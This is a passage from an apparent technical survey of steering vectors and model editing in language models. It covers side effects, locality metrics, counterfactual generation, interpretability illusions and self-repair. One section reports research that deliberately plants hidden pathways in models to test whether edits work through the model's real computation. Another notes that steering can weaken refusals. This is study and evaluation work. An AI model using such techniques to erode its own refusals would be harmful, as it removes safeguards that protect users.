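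Steering towards one behaviour can also increase a second, even when steering towards the second decreases the first. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign, and most of these held up under stricter tests.

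The usual quick check is to compute the cosine between two steering vectors and expect a side effect if it is high. But the cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't predict cases where steering with A has the opposite effect on B's behaviour to the one steering with B has on A's. Across the three models, the plain cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, and the best version differed between models.

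Several earlier studies found that steering a model towards unrelated traits can weaken its refusals, so some editors check that a new vector has a low cosine similarity with the refusal vector. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the confidence intervals excluded anything above 0.19. These results rule out the cosine as a moderately useful check. They don't prove that it carries no information about refusals, because with about 50 vectors per model, an equivalence test could not establish that the correlation lay within 0.2 of zero.

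All the scores depend on the judge model. A second judge model from a different company ranked a sample of answers very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. The judge's agreement with people is less certain. One researcher rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and their ratings met a preset threshold for agreement with the judge on only four behaviours.

### Forecasting a side effect

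Measuring a whole matrix for each new vector is expensive, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict side effects from ordinary, unsteered text:

1. Record the activations at the layer where the vector will go in and at a layer four or five layers later.
2. Fit a linear map $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour $j$, train a probe $r_j$ at the later layer to predict the judge's score.
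4. Forecast the effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ as $r_j^\top W v_i$.

The forecast for how steering behaviour A affects behaviour B can differ from the forecast for how steering B affects A, because it uses the steered behaviour's vector and the affected behaviour's probe. It required at most about 2,000 answers per model, all from unsteered models.

Among the tenth of side effects that the new method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. But the plain cosine was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time on its own largest predictions, and the differences between the two methods are within the margin of error. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new vector, where its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 to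 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. The new method can also forecast effects on behaviours that have no working steering vector.

The forecast is poor at finding the largest side effects. The tenth of cases it flagged contained only about a fifth of them. The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected, which explained 34% to 49% of the variation, than on the choice of vector, which explained 5% to 15%. An editor who can't test every behaviour should therefore always test those that change easily, such as initiative and giving examples, and use the forecast for the expected direction of change.

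### Side effects compared with prompting

Prompting has side effects too, so whether steering's are acceptable depends partly on what a prompt would have cost. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 19 steering methods with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. Their test suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the answer expresses the intended concept, and three measure whether the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The other 11 measure side effects:

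- the relevance and fluency of the answers
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

Yang and colleagues measured side effects with 11 metrics. They divided the deterioration in each metric by the metric's full range, then averaged the results. At many steering strengths, they plotted this average against how strongly the concept was expressed, using up to 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

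Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompt, but all of those also caused more side effects on average. A-PSR, which learns a vector and adjusts its strength at each token, raised the expression score in the larger model by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average side effect was 0.12, equivalent to every metric worsening by 12% of its range. Methods like A-PSR had beaten prompting on AxBench's overall score, which covers only the concept, relevance and fluency.

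Weighting the metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of these sets, no alternative beat the prompt on both counts. When the weights heavily favoured a few metrics, the share fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. Someone who cares mostly about one kind of damage may therefore find a steering method that suits them better.

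The average can also hide a severe loss on one metric. A score of 0.09 could mean that one metric fell from perfect to zero while the other ten stayed the same. Improvements on some metrics can also cancel damage on others. The metrics did not rank the methods consistently, especially in the smaller model, which is another reason to report all 11 separately.

Side effects also depend on the prompts. The next table gives the smaller model's results for prompts in English and in four other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish). Each score is a change on a scale from 0 to 2.

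| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The difference-of-means vector worked as well in the other languages as in English, but it reduced relevance more than twice as much. Someone who tested side effects only in English would have missed this, even after confirming that the intended effect held in the other languages.

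### Comparing an edited model with its former self

Papers on weight editing usually measure side effects by asking the edited model about facts that the edit should not touch and comparing its replies with the reference answers in a dataset. They call this measure specificity or locality. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that such scores measure the wrong thing.

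The model may have been unable to give the reference answer even before the edit. When Liu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on 2,000 questions from the ZsRE dataset, only about 33% of its replies agreed in substance with the reference answers. A reply that agrees may still be worded differently, for example as "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Only 0.5% of the agreeing replies matched the reference exactly.

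A common alternative gives the model the first words of the reference answer and checks whether it predicts each next token. This rewards fluency, because after "Massachusetts" a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Llama 3 still predicted 37.6% of the tokens on questions where it disagreed with the dataset, compared with 40.6% where it agreed.

Tests on CounterFact instead check whether the model still gives the old answer a higher probability than the edit's new one, which is too lenient. Suppose that, for a fact the edit should not change, the old answer's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.10 while the new answer's rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The model now usually gives a different answer, but it passes the test because 0.10 is still more than 0.05.

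Liu and colleagues compare the edited model with the unedited one, so they need no reference answer. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the next token at the end of the question, before and after the edit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}.$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is about 0.76 in the example above, counting everything else as a third outcome. A second measure, the share of the $k$ most likely tokens that stay the same, is easier to interpret. With $k = 1$, it is the share of questions on which the model's top choice is unchanged.

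To compare the measures, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT and varied the method's penalty for disturbing other facts over a 10,000-fold range. On CounterFact, the lenient reference score fell only from 89.7% with the strongest penalty to 87.1% with the weakest, while the share of unchanged top choices fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

They then compared ten editing methods. The results for two of them, again after 2,000 edits, show how much the choice of measure matters:

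| Measure | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: old answer still preferred (%) | 89.3 | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| CounterFact: top choice unchanged (%) | 100 | 76.8 | 71.2 |
| CounterFact: divergence | 0 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| ZsRE: reference tokens predicted (%) | 38.6 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| ZsRE: top choice unchanged (%) | 100 | 46.0 | 32.6 |
| ZsRE: divergence | 0 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

Both methods improved the model's reference score on ZsRE for facts they were supposed to leave alone, possibly because the edits taught the model the dataset's style of answer. AlphaEdit improved the score more, but in the direct comparison it changed the model's top choice on about two-thirds of the questions. This does not contradict AlphaEdit's better specificity in its original tests. Those tests made the edits in successive batches, and AlphaEdit's update has a term to protect earlier edits, whereas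 Liu and colleagues made all the edits at once.

The direct comparison covers only the first token of the reply, and it counts a harmless change of wording as a side effect. It also has to be interpreted alongside efficacy, the share of edits that work. For example, the editing method WISE left 97.7% of top choices on CounterFact unchanged, but only 18% of its edits worked.

### Running both models with the same random noise

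Longer replies are harder to compare because a language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Two runs of the same model usually produce different texts, so a difference between an edited and an unedited run may have nothing to do with the edit. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues remove this source of difference by using the same random numbers in both runs (*Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, 2024).

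They rely on a fact known as the Gumbel-max trick. A model gives each possible next token $w$ a score $\ell(w)$, called a logit, which it normally converts into a probability. Drawing a token from those probabilities is equivalent to adding an independent random number $u(w)$ from the Gumbel distribution to each score and taking the largest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_w\,\big[\ell(w) + u(w)\big].$$

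Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog", and the random numbers added to them are 0.1 and 0.9. "Dog" wins by 2.4 to 2.1. If an edit raises the score of "cat" to 2.2, "dog" still wins with the same random numbers, by 2.4 to 2.3. If the edit raises the score of "cat" to 2.5, "cat" wins by 2.6 to 2.4, and only the edit can have caused the change because the random numbers are the same.

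The method can also start from a text the original model has written. The researchers then draw random numbers that would have led the original model to choose each token in that text, and run the edited model with the same numbers. This gives a full counterfactual in Pearl's sense. The result depends on the assumption that sampling uses random numbers in this way, since other sampling schemes give the same probabilities but can match the original text with a different edited text.

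Snæbjarnarson and colleagues took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue them for up to 25 tokens, and then generated the edited model's version. Few of the sentences were related to the edits. After a MEMIT edit that moved the Louvre to Rome in GPT2-XL, the two versions typically stayed identical for only about half their length. The figure was about 30% for steering vectors and about 24% for instruction tuning.

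These figures sound worse than they are, because one changed token usually alters everything after it. A 5% chance of a change at each token would make most pairs diverge around the halfway point. The texts after the MEMIT edits stayed very close in meaning to the originals, with a similarity of about 0.98, compared with about 0.87 for steering and instruction tuning. Still, an edit to the location of one museum should not affect sentences about other subjects at all.

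Paired texts also show what kind of side effect an edit has. The researchers used MiMiC, a steering method that matches averages and covariances, to turn biographies of men into biographies of women. In 52.2% of cases, the new version used only female pronouns. The new version often changed the person's work too. For example, a professor of marketing and entrepreneurship became a professor of early childhood education. The steering vector may have contained that stereotype, or the model may have added it after writing "she". To test which, researchers could change only the pronoun in the original text and let the unedited model continue.

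### Reducing side effects

The simplest way to reduce side effects is to make the edit weaker. In SteerScope, side effects generally grew with the intended effect, so an editor can look for the lowest strength that is sufficient. For weight edits, a larger penalty on changing other facts works similarly. When Liu and colleagues raised MEMIT's penalty to ten times its usual size, the share of unchanged top choices on CounterFact rose from 76.8% to 86.5%, though a larger penalty also constrains the edit itself.

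A better direction can produce the same effect with a smaller change. Khorasani and colleagues prove this for the final layer. Let $w_t$ and $w_s$ be the output vectors of the wanted and unwanted words, and let $g = w_t - w_s$. For an edit of length $\epsilon$, the largest possible gain in the wanted word's lead is $\epsilon\lVert g \rVert$, and it comes from moving along $g$. Moving along $w_t$, which only promotes the wanted word, gains

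$$\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $w_t$. If $w_t = (3, 1)$ and $w_s = (2, 2)$, the cosine is 0.45, so the edit that ignores the unwanted word must be more than twice as long. The theorem says nothing about other words, and a short edit can still point in a harmful direction.

Training the edit on its results also helps. In SteerScope, learned interventions generally balanced effect and side effects better than directions computed from averages or taken from a sparse autoencoder. Making steering vectors perpendicular to one another does not always keep their effects separate. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work on personality traits in which perpendicular vectors still interfered with each other's behaviours, as we would expect if the angle between vectors is a poor predictor of their effects.

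In 2024, Sviatoslav Chalnev, Matthew Siu and Arthur Conmy introduced SAE-targeted steering, which chooses a steering vector by its measured effects. They record how various vectors change the sparse-autoencoder features active in the model's output, fit a linear map from vectors to those changes, and use the map to find a vector that raises the wanted feature while changing the others as little as possible. In their tests, this gave a better balance between steering and coherent text than difference of means or the autoencoder's own vectors. The method can only avoid side effects that the autoencoder has features for, so the edited model still needs testing on the behaviours that matter to its users.

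## Testing that the edit works through the model's own computation

An edit can produce the right answer on every test prompt through a computation that the unedited model never uses. This matters little for controlling the model on similar prompts, but it undermines claims about how the unedited model works. It also makes the edit's effects on new inputs harder to predict, since what researchers know about the model's usual computation may not apply.

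### How a swap can create its own route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how an interchange intervention can do this. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. On natural inputs, $x$ is −1 or 1 depending on the concept, and $y$ is always 0. Later layers use only $y$, and a $y$ value of 1 would produce the answer the editor wants.

The base activation is then (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). Swapping $x$ alone has no effect because nothing reads it, and swapping $y$ alone has no effect because both values are 0. Replacing the whole activation has no effect either. But suppose the editor swaps along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

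1. The base's value along $v$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and the source's is $1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$.
2. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the base gives (0, 1).

The swap activates $y$, so the model answers as if the concept had changed. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for a direction that makes the swap succeed, so it can find the diagonal.

Feed-forward blocks have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of each block turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, the matrix's null space, have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that an illusory direction probably exists in any feed-forward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the block plays no part in the task.

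Their test removes the part of the direction that lies in the null space and repeats the swap with the rest. In the example above, this leaves only $y$, and the effect disappears. They applied the test to GPT-2 small on sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple. Previous work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. It had found no significant role for the feed-forward block in layer 8.

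Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in that block's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each swap reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the average log-odds favored the wrong name.

| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers switched (%) |
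|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the feed-forward block | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in that activation | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without the part that the main copying heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Removing the null-space part eliminated most of the feed-forward direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the feed-forward block after replacing its weights with random numbers, so such a direction may not reflect anything the block has learned. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers compute for a token passes through it.

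The same mathematics applies to weight edits. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on one direction of the hidden activation, and these interventions almost stopped working without their null-space part. This would explain why ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues had observed. Makelov and colleagues don't count this against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

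### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". Natural inputs vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine feature direction will usually have a component in the null space.

They illustrate this with a small network that Makelov and colleagues used. For an input $x$, its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$. Its output, twice the second unit plus the third, is therefore $x$. Both papers treat the third unit as the one that carries the signal. Copying that unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But removing the null-space part of the unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap then gives only 1.8, so the test seems to reject a genuine direction.

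However, the 1.8 depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. A swap along that vector's line requires a vector of length 1 and gives 5, so the third unit passes, but so does the illusory direction (1, 1, 0). Because the network has only one output, removing the null-space part from any direction that affects the output leaves a vector on the same line. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction look like the genuine one. In real models, they rely on the boundaries between components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

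Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The feed-forward direction switched only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The log-odds measure can also make a trivial change look large. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds preference for it falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. The average preference in their experiments was also about 33 to 1, far from the nearly even odds in that example.

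The objection to the experiments on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each DAS direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only represent "give this answer", and would probably fail on other facts.

The disagreement is now mostly about interpretation. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result on names: about 4% of swaps succeeded in the feed-forward block and 70% in the residual stream. They also expect such feed-forward directions to be common, but regard them as evidence of latent causal structure. The result with random weights makes it hard to regard that structure as something the model learned. An editor can avoid much of the problem by searching for a direction in the residual stream, training it on many pairs and testing it on others.

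### Leaving the range of natural activations

In the two-coordinate example, no natural input produces the edited activation (0, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined how common such activations are. They tested mean-difference edits and sparse-autoencoder reconstructions in Llama 3 8B, and Boundless DAS on the earlier task about price ranges. For each method, they measured the earth mover's distance between the edited activations and the natural ones they were meant to match. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another.

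For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between comparable sets of natural activations. This is a difference between groups, so it doesn't measure what share of individual edits left the natural range.

Swapping can produce unnatural activations even when both inputs are ordinary. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinates avoid this problem.

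An edit that moves activations outside their natural range is harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if those layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing the coordinate from 2 to 5 doesn't change the answer, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other coordinates' values.

The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, Grant and colleagues' term for parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an edit. In one of their examples, inputs of class A have the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network outputs "A" if any is active. Natural class A inputs activate only the first or second unit. The third unit is active only when $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ is positive, which never happens on natural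 inputs.

Adding the mean difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), makes the network output "A" for both class B inputs. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the edit activates the first unit, as some class A inputs do. But (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit. The same vector therefore works through a normal route on the first input and a hidden route on the second.

Hidden pathways can also cause unintended behavior in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and a context value $c$ that makes this answer more likely. On the input that activated the third unit, the edited network answers "A" when $c$ is low but switches to "C" when $c$ exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, the network never answers "C" when $c$ is below 1. Testing only low values of $c$ would miss this change.

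Adding a penalty to DAS can reduce divergence by pulling each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. With a small penalty, Boundless DAS kept its accuracy while its edited activations moved closer to natural ones. In small synthetic networks, directions trained with such a penalty also worked better on classes not used in training. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance from natural activations doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways.

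### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits used the model's own computation, so there are no known cases on which to test a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created known cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models' tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

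Each planted unit measures the input to a later feed-forward block along a chosen direction and becomes active only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly higher than the largest value on any benchmark prompt, so the units changed no answers until an edit activated them. They planted 24 units at a time, with outputs of four kinds:

- New units affected the output directly.
- Hijacking units drove one existing neuron.
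- Distributed units drove 64 existing neurons.
- In-range units drove 128 existing neurons, but kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

Across 928 configurations, they made about 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream, using full replacement, mean differences and several forms of DAS. They then switched off the planted units and counted a successful edit as a wrong-mechanism success if the answer changed back.

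The detector they propose, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), needs no such labels. For every feed-forward neuron after the edited layer, it uses the range from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile on natural prompts with the same answer as the edited run. It reruns the edited prompt with every neuron clamped to its range, one layer at a time, so later layers receive the clamped values. If $L$ is the log-odds between the two answers in the edited run and $L_{\text{clamp}}$ is the log-odds after clamping, the score is

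$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(L)\,(L - L_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{\text{median of } |L| \text{ on natural prompts}}.$$

Suppose the edited run favours the new answer by 3, clamping makes the model favour the old answer by 1, and the typical natural margin is 4. The score is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, so the edit relied on unusual activity for an effect as large as the typical natural margin. If clamping reduced the edited run's margin only from 3 to 2.8, the score would be (3 − 2.8)/4 = 0.05.

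A variant first projects each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations. This can correct unusual combinations of values as well as unusual individual values. The table compares both versions with a third measure, the distance from the edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour. The scores are AUROCs for distinguishing successful edits that work through the wrong mechanism from other successful edits, so 0.5 is chance. "Visible" covers the three kinds of pathway that can push individual neurons outside their normal ranges.

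| Model and task | Distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
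| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than chance at identifying genuine successes, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change was enough to activate a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needed a larger one. Choosing edits for their closeness to natural activations would therefore sometimes have favored those that worked through the wrong mechanism.

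Clamping did much better on visible pathways, but Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check because these pathways produce the activity that clamping removes. Clamping the new units is almost the same as switching them off. The in-range pathways are the harder test, and even the projected version was near chance on them for gender in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

The results are also somewhat unstable, which the averages don't show. When Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 interventions on gender, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways. When they repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

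### What DAS finds

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways, then ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 main directions of variation in the activations or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contain the model's real signal, the restricted version should fail. The table gives ranges over the three visible kinds and counts a success as planted if the planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin.

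| Model | DAS successes that were planted, gender (%) | DAS successes that were planted, agreement (%) | Restricted DAS success rate, gender (%) | Restricted successes that were planted, gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 12–26 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 | 16–20 | 76–89 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 | 14–18 | 92–98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 | 8–10 | about 100 |

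On the gender task, DAS mostly found the planted pathways, even when it could have used the model's own signal. It relied on them less on the agreement task, probably because the natural signal was stronger. DAS also used in-range pathways much less, with a planted share of 6% to 25% on gender. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about mechanism if an easier route exists.

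In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers largely corrected ordinary DAS on the gender task. The planted share for visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not correct restricted DAS, whose remaining successes on gender were still at least 92% planted. The penalty can steer the search towards the model's own signal only if that signal is available.

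The planted pathways show what DAS can exploit, but not how often such pathways exist naturally, so Liu and Chen looked for successful edits with an HPC above 1 in the unmodified models. The share was at most 0.8% for full replacement, mean differences and unrestricted DAS. Restricted DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B when they excluded only one main direction and the direction from ordinary DAS, but none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. They think the model's real signal probably extends beyond a few main directions.

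Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1, all from edits at the final token. Ordinary DAS at that token produced only 2 such cases in 808 successes. The cases with an HPC above 1 may be wrong-mechanism successes, but nobody can confirm this without an answer key.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence only about visible pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that worked through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that worked through in-range ones. HPC also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it can miss routes through attention or other tokens. These results also don't settle the dispute about illusory directions in feed-forward blocks, because Liu and Chen edited the residual stream, where Makelov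 and colleagues expect fewer problems.

### Self-repair

Clamping can also give a misleading score if later layers react to it. So can any test that removes a component or suppresses a feature to see whether the model relies on it, because later parts of the model may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They distinguished the layer's direct effect on the answer, with all later layers held at their original values, from its total effect, with later layers allowed to change.

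Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Measuring only the total effect would therefore have greatly understated the removed layer's contribution.

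Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon in individual attention heads, on general text and across several families of models. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

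Part of this effect occurs without any backup component. Before a model computes its word scores, it divides the final activation by a measure of the activation's size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so dividing by its size leaves the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the right word's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it enlarges the remaining contributions by 2%. The score falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so rescaling has restored 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains roughly 30% of self-repair on average, though they consider this figure imprecise. They suggest holding the scaling factor fixed during the test. They also suggest replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt rather than with zeros, because zeros change the activation's size more.

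The researcher can test whether a component is a backup by removing it together with the original component, as the notes page *Causal Interventions* recommends. Suppose removing head A lowers the score by 0.2, removing head B lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. If the heads worked independently, we would expect a drop of about 0.3, so the extra 0.5 suggests that each can partly replace the other. Removing two heads also disturbs the model more than removing one, so as a control the researcher can remove A with an unrelated head whose removal alone has a similar effect to B's. A small drop after removing both A and B would rule out B as an important backup, but another component could still be compensating.

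## Whether the edited direction is unique and the result carries over

A researcher whose edit works may want to claim that its direction is the only one for the concept, or that the edit will also work on inputs unlike those tested. These claims need different evidence, because a vector can work everywhere even if many others work equally well, and a model's only direction for a concept may still have no effect in some settings.

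### Many vectors with the same effect

Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of an activation's two coordinates. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (−1, 2) then has the same effect on the output, so no test of the output can show which of these vectors is the feature, even though the first two are perpendicular and the third points partly away from the first.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. For a small edit, the output scores change by about $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each score is to each coordinate of the activation. If the output ignores some direction $v_0$, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

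$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and $v$ and $v + v_0$ are equally good steering vectors. Since $v_0$ can have any length, there are infinitely many such vectors.

The proof relies on this linear approximation and needs a direction that doesn't affect the output on any prompt, because $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. The evidence that such directions are plentiful is indirect. On 200 prompts, the activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 139 directions, depending on the model and layer. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions, and later layers may respond to a direction in which natural activations don't vary, as planted pathways do. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the unused directions affect the output.

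They tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added ten random perpendicular directions to each vector, one at a time, and used classifiers to score the trait in the model's answers. They measured the change with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average $d$ for each trait and model was between 0.06 and 0.19. They also compared each vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet $d$ never exceeded about 0.25.

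These results show that the vectors get similar classifier scores, which is weaker than showing that they have the same effect on the output. When the added direction was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as steering did. The classifier scores for truthfulness and agreeableness also differed by about $d = 0.7$ in one set of prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these differences to noisy classifiers, but noise should make $d$ smaller, because it increases the standard deviation.

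Other experiments found the same thing without the linear approximation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors to teach a model facts such as that "City 12345" stands for London. Vectors trained from different random seeds had low cosine similarity. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B from seven styles of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour built from different styles had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no style clearly worked better than the others. With at least 200 examples, vectors from the same style had cosine similarities above 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the low values.

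This doesn't make steering less useful, since someone who wants more formal answers can use any vector that produces them. But the success of one vector doesn't show that the model represents formality along it, and two researchers whose vectors have a low cosine similarity may still have found the same concept.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

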